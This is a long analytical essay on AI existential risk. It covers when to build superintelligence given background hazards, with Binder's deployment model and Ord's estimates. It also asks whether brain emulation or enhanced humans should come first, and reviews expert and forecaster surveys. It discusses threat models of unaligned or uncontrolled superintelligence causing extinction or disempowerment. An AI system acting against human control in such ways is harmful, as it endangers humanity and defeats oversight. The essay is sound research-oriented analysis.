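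The distinction explains why the order of arrival can matter more than the date. Suppose that every technology, along with the research that makes it safe, arrived twenty years sooner. People would be about as well prepared for each step, so the transition risks would hardly change, but they would face twenty fewer years of background risk. *Global catastrophic risk*, an archived Wikipedia article, gives 1 in 14,000 a year as an upper limit on natural extinction risk, so avoiding twenty years of it would lower the risk by at most 0.14 percentage points. Reversing the order in the example above changed the odds by 14 points, about a hundred times that maximum.

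It is best to develop a single technology quickly when the background risk is high and preparation does little to reduce the transition risk. In 1999, Yudkowsky believed that both conditions held. Waiting is best when the background risk is low and each year of work makes the transition safer.

By 2014 Bostrom was closer to the second position. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading group on his book, he thought the background risks were low compared with the transition risk from AI, and this was a big part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. Better hardware also lowers the skill needed to build a seed AI. In 2002 he had written that early superintelligence was desirable. The two views are compatible if the aim is for AI to arrive before nanotechnology but for neither to arrive soon.

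Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same instalment, questioned the low estimate of background risk. She appealed to the "Great Filter", the idea that because we see no alien civilisations, at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. A hostile superintelligence would be a poor candidate, since it could spread through space itself and be just as visible, so a filter ahead of us would be evidence of some other danger.

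In his 2002 paper, Bostrom replied that several steps in the evolutionary past, including the appearance of the first self-copying molecules, may have been improbable enough to explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. He concluded that the argument is little evidence about humanity's chances unless someone finds independently evolved life on another planet, which would be bad news.

### How long to wait

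In 2021 Binder expressed the trade-off as a simple mathematical model of when to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he treats as a superintelligent system. The chance of success is *s* × *q*, as in the comparison rule, but both numbers now depend on the length of the wait. A longer wait lowers *s*, because other dangers could destroy humanity first, with a yearly rate *h* called the background hazard. It also raises *q*, because safety research continues. The model assumes that an aligned superintelligence lets humanity achieve its full potential and an unaligned one causes extinction, with no outcomes in between.

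Waiting one more year costs a fraction *h* of the chance of success, because humanity may not last the year. In return, *q* goes up. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

(yearly gain in *q*) ÷ *q* > *h*

and the best time to build is when the two sides are equal.

The relative gain in AI's chance of going well determines how much background danger is worth accepting. Raising that chance by one percentage point is a 10% gain if it started at 10%, but only about a 1% gain if it started at 90%. Someone who thinks AI would almost certainly go badly today should therefore accept much more background danger for the same one-point improvement.

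To get definite answers, Binder assumes that *h* stays constant and that the risk from AI falls by a constant proportion *k* each year. If the risk is currently *r*, then *q* is 1 − *r*, and the next year adds about *k* × *r* to it. Setting *k* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) equal to *h* and solving for *r* gives the highest AI risk worth accepting:

*r* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

In Binder's example, the hazard is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year. The acceptable risk is then 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%.

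Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. It takes about 30 years to reach the acceptable risk of 1%, so that is the best wait. If the hazard is 3% a year instead, the acceptable risk is 0.03 ÷ 0.13, or 23%. The 20% starting risk is already below that, so the best wait is zero. The table gives the chance of success for several waits, all with the same AI risk.

| Length of wait | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 1% a year | Hazard of 3% a year |
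|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 92% | 84% | 69% |
| 30 years | 96% | 73% | 40% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% | 5% |

With these figures, building at once is best when the hazard is 2.5% a year or more. At 3% a year, no amount of progress in safety could justify waiting longer than about seven and a half years, because by then humanity's chance of still being alive would have dropped below the 80% chance of success from building immediately.

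The condition compares building now only with waiting a moment longer, and Binder warns that it can miss a better date further off. If safety research made no progress for twenty years and then achieved a breakthrough, the condition would favour building now, although waiting for the breakthrough might be far better.

Binder also worried about who makes the decision. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because a war could destroy the government and leave most people alive. If it puts its own danger at 1% a year, it should accept an AI risk of up to 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Sharing a safety technique can then increase the danger. If the AI risk is 12% and a laboratory publishes a technique that halves it, the government builds at 6%, much sooner than is good for everyone else.

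Competition can have a similar effect even when everyone cares about humanity. A careful developer's AI might have an 80% chance of going well, and a careless rival's AI a 40% chance. If the rival has a 5% chance of finishing in any given year, waiting a year lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5% of the 40-point difference, or 2 percentage points. In the example above, the first year of safety work adds 2 points, so waiting has no net benefit. This reason for hurrying does not depend on asteroids or pandemics, and an agreement that stopped both developers would remove it.

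### What Ord's estimates imply

Ord gave the best-known estimates of the background hazard in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his personal probabilities that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Chance over 100 years | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
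| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.2% |

Most of the remainder comes from other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. 80,000 Hours' *#72*, an interview released with the book, describes the total as a 1 in 6 chance that humanity loses its long-term future this century.

Without AI, the total risk falls from about 17% to about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. These figures allow a rough test of the idea that humanity needs AI to rescue it. A superintelligence that arrived today and ended every other danger would remove about 7 percentage points of risk over the century. If it had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, it would add more risk than it removed. Over two centuries it would remove about 14 points, so the benefit would eventually exceed the risk, but humanity would have no need to rush.

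Binder's model gives a similar answer. With a hazard of 0.07% a year, and an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best wait is about 34 years. Ord's numbers are too rough for that much precision. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The best wait falls to 11 years if the true hazard is ten times higher, and rises to 57 years if it is ten times lower.

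The hazard would justify building at once only if it reached 2.5% a year. Over a century, that is a 92% chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's prospects. Ord puts that chance at 7%. Anyone who defends haste on these grounds must be nearly as pessimistic about the other dangers as Yudkowsky was in 1999, or think that waiting does little to make AI safer.

The second possibility is harder to dismiss. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. With Ord's hazard and AI risk falling by 10% a year, a fourteen-year delay would raise the chance of success from 80% to 94%, close to the maximum of 97%. If AI risk fell by 1% a year, the same delay would raise the chance of success to only 82%. If it fell by less than about 0.3% a year, waiting would do more harm than good. The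 10% rate is Binder's illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

Like the comparison rule, all of these calculations leave out who lives to enjoy the good outcome. Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view and favors much less delay.

*The Precipice* may also overstate both risks. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are much less dangerous than Ord believes. A lower pandemic risk makes waiting less dangerous, but a lower AI risk reduces the benefit of waiting, so the best date could be earlier or later. If both risks are small, getting the date right also matters much less.

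In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates but declined to give new numbers because none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiry. Neither change matters much to the timing of AI. Even a tenfold rise in his nuclear estimate would add only about 0.01% a year to the background hazard.

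He saw both encouraging and worrying signs for AI. Language models do not inherently pursue goals, and they learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, so the remaining problem is to make them care about those values. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, which he expected to encourage riskier decisions.

### If AI makes the other dangers worse

Ord's view of pandemics was also mixed, partly because of AI. Very few people want to release a catastrophic disease, but language models could help more people learn how to make one, which raises the chance that one of them will want to release it.

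The hazard that superintelligence is supposed to remove may grow while superintelligence is being developed, which is a problem for the idea of AI as rescuer. Forethought lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring, and expects some of the resulting challenges to arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. Bostrom's preferred order, with superintelligence before nanotechnology, may therefore be unavailable. AI systems that are good at research but well short of superintelligence could produce nanotechnology first, when there is no superintelligence to help defend against it.

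A higher hazard shortens the best wait in Binder's model, but by less than one might expect. If AI made a catastrophe from engineered pandemics ten times more likely, raising the risk from Ord's 1 in 30 to 1 in 3, the background hazard would rise to about 0.45% a year and the best wait would fall from 34 years to about 15.

The danger of a pause also depends on when it starts. If it starts before AI can help people make such weapons, the hazard stays near its old level. A pause of the same length could be much more dangerous if it starts afterwards, because the world would face the new weapons without a superintelligence to protect it, unless people also restrict the AI systems that already exist.

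Delay can improve more than the AI itself. Forethought argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are only feasible before an intelligence explosion. If these measures affect whether an aligned superintelligence leads to a good outcome, *q* should account for them too, and the case for delay is stronger than it would be based on alignment research alone.

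Technologies other than AI could also provide some protection. Ord points to genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown germ in waste water or airport air, and to filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean the air in shared buildings. These work against both new and familiar diseases, and research on them does not help anyone build a weapon. They are good examples of differential technological development because they reduce the background hazard without adding a transition risk.

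If people kept reducing the hazard in this way, one of Binder's conclusions would no longer hold. He points out that if the hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually build a superintelligence no matter how dangerous it is, because the alternative is certain extinction. Ord hopes instead for what he calls existential security, in which humanity brings existential risk down to a low level and keeps it there. If the hazard started at 0.07% a year and halved every fifty years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 5%. Building a superintelligence at any time would then lower humanity's chance of survival if its risk could never be brought below that total. Bostrom's 2002 definition complicates the comparison, because a civilisation that survived in this way but never went beyond its present abilities would still count as an existential disaster.

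## Brain emulation or enhanced humans before AI

Waiting can give alignment research more time. It could also let emulated or enhanced people build the first superintelligence, and they might do it better than today's researchers. In 1999 Yudkowsky rejected uploading mainly because he thought nanotechnology would destroy the world before uploading was possible. His next argument for AI did not depend on that prediction.

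### Why Yudkowsky still chose AI in 2008

Yudkowsky made the case for AI over brain emulation or enhanced humans in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His main claim was that AI would probably come before either, whatever people preferred. He was not recommending AI as the safe option, because by then he believed a badly designed AI would kill everyone.

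He began with an extreme alternative, in which researchers scan a person into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent. An emulation has to reproduce every quirk of biology that affects thought, so it needs a computer considerably more powerful than the brain. The scan would most probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce desktop computers with more processing power than all human brains combined. Neuroscientists would have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neural circuits. So by the time anyone could upload a person, AI researchers would have far more computing power than they needed and probably much better cognitive science.

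Upgrading the copy would be harder still, because the people doing it would have to know what each part of the brain contributes to intelligence and keep the upgraded mind sane. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can trigger schizophrenia. Yudkowsky compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build an AI from scratch.

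He had a different objection to modest enhancement. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 produces nobody smarter than people already alive, so it might be better to find an extremely smart person and put them to work. Enhancement beyond the human range would be dangerous, since an unstable genius might build a self-improving AI. He also feared that regulators would refuse to approve the experiments.

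In objecting to modest enhancement, Yudkowsky overlooks how many more highly intelligent people it could produce. On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a normal curve puts about 32 people in a million above 160. If enhancement raised the average of a million children to 115 and left the spread unchanged, about 1,350 of them would score above 160. Alignment research could benefit from having about forty times as many such people, even if none were cleverer than the cleverest person alive. Yudkowsky's objection is decisive only if the problem requires a mind more capable than any that exists.

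He conceded that a kind human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to put in deliberately. He did not claim to be very confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might change jobs if someone found a better technique. But he would not stop work on Friendly AI in the hope that enhanced people would solve the problem, because waiting for them could be fatal if AI arrived first, and his work would have done no harm if they did.

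His prediction about the order has held up better than his comparison of the dangers. AI has advanced very quickly without anyone scanning a human brain to emulate it. But he also favoured AI partly because designers could build in wide safety margins from the start, which evolution had not done for the brain. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of data instead of designing the inner workings part by part, so the systems have some of the tangled quality that made him doubt anyone could safely improve a brain.

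### What emulations could do for AI safety

Even people who expected AI to come first often wished that brain emulation would. Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), mentions an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer start to the age of AGI. Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon on the question, recalled that nearly everyone there hoped for emulation first, including Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The exceptions were people who were building AGI themselves. The poll is weak evidence about the technology, but it does show that Yudkowsky was working on AI while hoping emulation would come first.

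Salamon and Shulman's first reason was that psychologists already know a lot about how people behave, so a project could choose whom to emulate, and design institutions for emulated people, before the technology existed. Nobody can prepare as well for an AI whose design is still unknown. Emulation is also closer to all-or-nothing, because a copy that works at all should have roughly the original person's motives. An AI developer in a hurry, by contrast, can build a working product while neglecting its motives.

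Speed was another reason to want emulations before AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations run a thousand times faster than people, those four years give them four thousand years of thinking time to make AI safe. Fast emulations could also monitor later and less humanlike AIs.

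Computers would seem slow to such minds. To someone thinking a thousand times faster, a day-long experiment would seem to take nearly three years. Trial and error with huge amounts of computing would become tedious, and working out the theory would be quick by comparison. Shulman expected this to make the builders of the first AI more likely to understand it. A critic in the same online discussion replied that slow computers might just as well encourage laborious programming, and that researchers with a good theory of intelligence could still care too little about their AI's goals.

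Copying emulations would also have political consequences. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could keep an agreement that ordinary rivals would break, such as a promise not to race towards AI, but it could also override everyone else's values. Salamon pointed out that an emulation's owner could restore it from a saved copy whenever its loyalties drifted, which would be as useful to a dictatorship as to a careful laboratory.

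Hanson was more relaxed about emulations. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he treated the paper as support for a broader claim he had already disputed with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy where vast numbers of emulated workers still compete in markets. In a passage collected in *brain emulation*, an online index of book extracts, he also explains why emulation might need less theory than AI. A programmer can run old software on a new machine by writing an emulator for the old machine, without understanding the software itself. This is a fair answer to part of Yudkowsky's argument, because copying a brain and running it faster may not require the understanding that improving it does.

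Whether Hanson's world would be a good outcome depends on how competition affects the people in it. Salamon worried that employers might learn to engineer job skills separately from the human traits that now come with them. Productive minds without those traits could then outnumber minds that anyone today would recognise as people.

### Two transitions instead of one

Emulations or somebody else would probably go on to build AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore counted two dangerous steps on this route, the arrival of emulations and a later transition to AI, which he considered more powerful than emulations. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his view as being that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that it is unclear whether the two transitions together are safer than going straight to AI.

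He gave no figures, but the condition is easy to work out. Call the risk of catastrophe *r* if people build AI directly, *e* for the arrival of emulations, and *r*₂ for the AI that follows them. The chance of getting through is 1 − *r* on the direct route and (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*₂) by way of emulation. Emulation first is safer when

*r*₂ < (*r* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

With an illustrative 15% for *e*, the later AI has to be safer than the direct one by the following amounts.

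| Risk if people build AI directly | The later AI's risk must be below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 90% | 88% |

Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe should want emulation first if it would make AI even slightly safer. But if they put the risk below 15%, they should not want emulation first, because developing it would be more dangerous than the transition to AI it is supposed to make safer. This fits Bostrom's view that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans controlling AI.

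He had several reasons to expect the second transition to be safer than going directly to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. If they were also smarter than ordinary people, they might do better work on the control problem. The leading group in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI undisturbed.

However, the first transition, to brain emulation, may be less safe than it looks. We can't predict much about how modified copies would behave from how people behave. A copy good enough to do a job may not be good enough to preserve its original's values, and human nature may be a poor template anyway. Emulations also might not take over more gradually than AI. A gradual change would leave more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make several powers more likely to end up sharing control, which Bostrom thought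 a bad sign.

Some critics feared that emulation could lead to something worse than extinction. An AI with an arbitrary goal would probably kill people, but an emulated sociopath might want them to suffer. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, replied that attempts at Friendly AI carry a similar danger, because an AI that narrowly misses its target would still care about people, but in the wrong way. He thought this was more likely if the AI's makers copied its values from humans automatically than if they wrote them by hand, though others did not find that obvious.

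The danger can matter even if it is small. In the middle row of the table, if emulations halve the risk from the later AI to 20%, the route through emulation succeeds 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.8), against 60% for AI built directly. An 8% chance of a future as bad as a good outcome is good would cancel that advantage, if direct AI had no such chance. One proposed safeguard was to upload a thousand people at once, so that the decent majority could restrain the others. That works less well if Shulman is right about copies, since one person's loyal copies could come to outnumber everyone else.

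### Aiming for emulation and getting something else

Shulman pointed out that even if a world with emulations is safer, working towards one may not help, because a research programme may have little chance of creating that world and a large chance of having some other effect.

Bostrom worried most about neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. He considered it the most dangerous of the machine routes. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that attempts at emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first, then a crude copy of a person with a "distorted human-ish mind", and only later a faithful copy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered whether the unreliable minds could help to make better ones.

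Salamon listed three requirements for emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the neuroscience to interpret the images. Progress in any of them also speeds up brain-like AI. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the easiest to speed up with funding, but she was least sure whether extra funding would help emulation more than AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes a firmer position, arguing that solving nearly all the problems would be excellent but solving anything from 5% to 95% of them would be bad, and that a programme that makes real progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

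A small harm could outweigh the benefit of trying to develop emulation first. In the middle row, the chance of success is 68% if emulation comes first and 60% if AI does. Suppose emulation has a 5% chance of coming first, and a large research programme raises that to 7%. Each extra point adds 0.08 of a percentage point to humanity's odds, so the programme adds 0.16. If it also made AI come sooner, with less preparation, and so reduced the 60% to 59.8%, it would do more harm than good.

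The margin is larger for someone pessimistic about AI. If AI built directly has a 10% chance of going well and the route through emulation has a 42% chance, the same programme adds about 0.64 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. It is then worthwhile unless it lowers the 10% chance for AI built directly to about 9.3% or less. The case for funding emulation depends on a strong preference for that order or good evidence that the research will not spill over, so a person can wish emulation had come first without being committed to funding it.

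### Enhanced people and a halt to AI

Enhancement avoids part of this problem because it begins with a working brain. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to improve human biological intelligence first, for example by genetic engineering. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who studies such methods, rates emulation as harder, more speculative and riskier than genetic methods because it has to build a mind from nothing instead of modifying one that already works.

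Genetic methods also need no theory of intelligence. Researchers compare the genomes and test scores of many people, find which variants go with higher scores, and use the results to rate new genomes. Benson-Tilsen accepts that IQ is a very imperfect measure of problem-solving ability but thinks it is good enough for this purpose. He attributes more than 70% of the variation in IQ among people living today to genetic differences. That does not mean anyone can yet predict this variation from DNA, let alone safely increase it.

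Yudkowsky has come to favor human enhancement more as he has lost hope in AI, but he and Soares still deny that enhanced people could compete with AI systems. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the idea to building cyborg horses with 1908 technology to race the Model T. They are no more hopeful about brain-computer interfaces, because screens already deliver information about as fast as people can absorb it, and loading knowledge into a brain would require scientists to decode how the brain stores it. Partial progress on that might help AI researchers first.

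The 2025 proposal is to halt AI research everywhere and use the time to raise people much more intelligent than today's researchers, because such people might find a way out of the danger. The 2008 chapter discussed whether enhancement could win a race against AI, but the 2025 proposal would stop the race, so it depends on whether the halt can last.

Enhanced people might also make the halt easier to keep. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that with millions of geniuses curing cancer and ageing, the public would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and its builders would find their work harder to justify. The argument is strongest later, once the geniuses are producing results. It also assumes that few of them would choose to build AI, whereas Yudkowsky supported enhancement in 1999 partly because he expected that many would.

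### Whether either could arrive in time

In 2014, *SRG 4*, from the reading group on *Superintelligence*, summarised Bostrom as thinking that brain emulation and biological enhancement would both probably succeed after enough steady progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. AI has since advanced much faster than the other two.

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites a median date of 2064 for emulation from Anders Sandberg, who has long researched the subject. It also notes that nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail, that neuroscientists could not fully interpret such a scan, and that computers may not be powerful enough to run the result. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. That brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as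 many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Both are real advances, but a map of connections leaves out much of what determines how each cell responds.

Supporters of emulation know that time is short. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) includes a keynote by Sandberg whose title describes emulation and AI as a match made in heaven, a race between tortoise and hare, or "Too Little, Too Late". The programme of Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) has a heading for "lo-fi approaches", meaning cruder imitations that might be ready sooner. These would save time by giving up the fidelity that was supposed to make emulations trustworthy. AI could speed up brain science, as Salamon suggested, but the systems best able to do so are the ones that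 emulation was meant to precede.

Embryo selection is further along. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering parents genetic predictions of their embryos' intelligence. But choosing among a few embryos has modest effects. If the predicted scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 4 IQ points, and the predictions are accurate on average, the best of ten will be about 6 points above the couple's average. The best of a hundred will be only about 10 points above, and one round of fertility treatment rarely yields even ten usable embryos.

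Larger gains would need repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory or edits to many genes at once. Repeated selection depends on making eggs and sperm from other cells. Biologists have done this in mice, but by 2025 they had not turned it into a usable human treatment. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He Jiankui had tried to alter a single gene, while intelligence involves thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, began work on embryo editing in 2025, but their stated aim was to prevent disease.

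Even a perfect method would be slow, because the children have to grow up. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, when a child conceived in 2027 would be about 12. That child would be about 25 in 2052. An enhancement that worked on adults would avoid this wait, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe human augmentation in general as in its infancy. Unless AI development is halted or slows dramatically, neither emulation nor a generation of enhanced researchers is likely to arrive before superintelligence.

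If Ord's figures are right, other dangers pose a risk of 0.07% a year, which adds up to less than 2% over a halt of 25 years. The larger risk is that the halt fails. If it had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting 25 years and a 46% chance of lasting until 2064.

For someone pessimistic about AI built now, a halt is worth attempting even though it might fail. If AI built now has a 10% chance of going well, AI built by enhanced people has a 60% chance, and a failed halt leaves the odds unchanged, then attempting the halt raises humanity's chances from 10% to about 40%. Someone who gives AI built now a 50% chance has much less to gain, because under the same assumptions the attempt raises the odds from 50% to about 55%. But if the halt failed and less careful developers then built AI, with a 30% chance of success, the attempt would lower humanity's odds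 to about 47%.

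## Surveys of experts and forecasters, 2008 to 2026

Most of the probabilities given so far were either one person's judgement or made up for illustration. Surveys collect many people's estimates, but the median estimate of the danger from AI has ranged from 0.4% to about 50%, depending on how the question is worded and who answers. Few surveys include a question about whether any of the alternatives would be safer.

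### Superintelligence beside nanotechnology in 2008

At a conference on global catastrophic risks held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave participants an informal questionnaire. It asked how likely various dangers were to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for engineered pandemics, 1% for nuclear war, and 19% for all causes together. None of these estimates is conditional on anyone building a superintelligence.

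Participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing at least a million people and AI a 10% chance. But they thought an AI disaster of that size was much more likely than a nanotechnology one to cause human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against taking the results too seriously, and the participants were not a random sample, since they were attending a conference on catastrophes.

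### What AI researchers answer

Later surveys went to AI researchers in general. In a poll run between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity if it came to exist. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%.

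AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. Its first, in 2016, had responses from 352 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median answers of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 10% for one that was bad on balance and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Machines that meet the survey's condition need not be superintelligent.

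Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They repeated the 2016 question and also asked about AI in general, without assuming that the machines in the 2016 question would ever exist.

| What the 2023 survey asked for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
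| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Share given to an "extremely bad" outcome, if machines outdo people at every task | 5% | 9% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the first row, yet its median is twice as high. Different researchers answered the first three versions, so no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

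The last row has the lowest mean of the four, even though it assumes the machines arrive, which should raise the estimate. Respondents may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, probably also left less for the worst one. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

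AI Impacts defends the series in an *FAQ* on its methods, partly on the grounds that different versions of the question give similar medians. This is partly fair, since every median in the table is 5% or 10%, but the higher figure is twice the lower.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gives very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is nearly 18%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the probability to adopt if you trust all five equally, so the mean is often more relevant to decisions about a catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines used the median and left out the part of the question about disempowerment.

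### The fourth survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

The fullest press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by only about two points. Because people like round numbers, few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one to the other. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a few dozen of those had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The survey is decent evidence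 that concern had grown a little, but not that it had doubled.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem. In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. The rate in 2023 was 15%, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. The organisers had tried to prevent this by revealing little about the questions in advance. But with a response rate of 10%, even a moderate bias matters. If the people who ignored the 2024 invitation would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%.

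The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

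### People who work on AI risk

Specialists in AI risk give higher estimates. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable overall than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

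Neither question set a deadline or assumed that anyone would build a superintelligence. They also covered much more than extinction.

At about the same time, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations. They asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's second question left out. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, although the broader question would be expected to produce higher answers than Bensinger's.

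Two differences between the surveys help explain this. MIRI staff made up 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, against 2% in the other, and they averaged 80% on his second question. Without them and the people who named no employer, his mean falls from 40% to 28%. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the other survey offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to think low answers were normal.

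In the most recent survey of this kind, held in February 2026 before the Summit on Existential Security, attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This is often quoted as an estimate of AI risk, but the question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of his probability of extinction came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. Some would not have counted a future run by AI systems as disempowerment if it still reflected human values. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but one that might not be bad.

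It is hard to know how much weight to give specialists' views. They have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone, but people who consider AI harmless rarely choose a career in reducing its risks. An interested audience can be even more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees of an event at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%.

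### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether groups would disagree less after hearing each other's arguments. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group and then joined mixed teams. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

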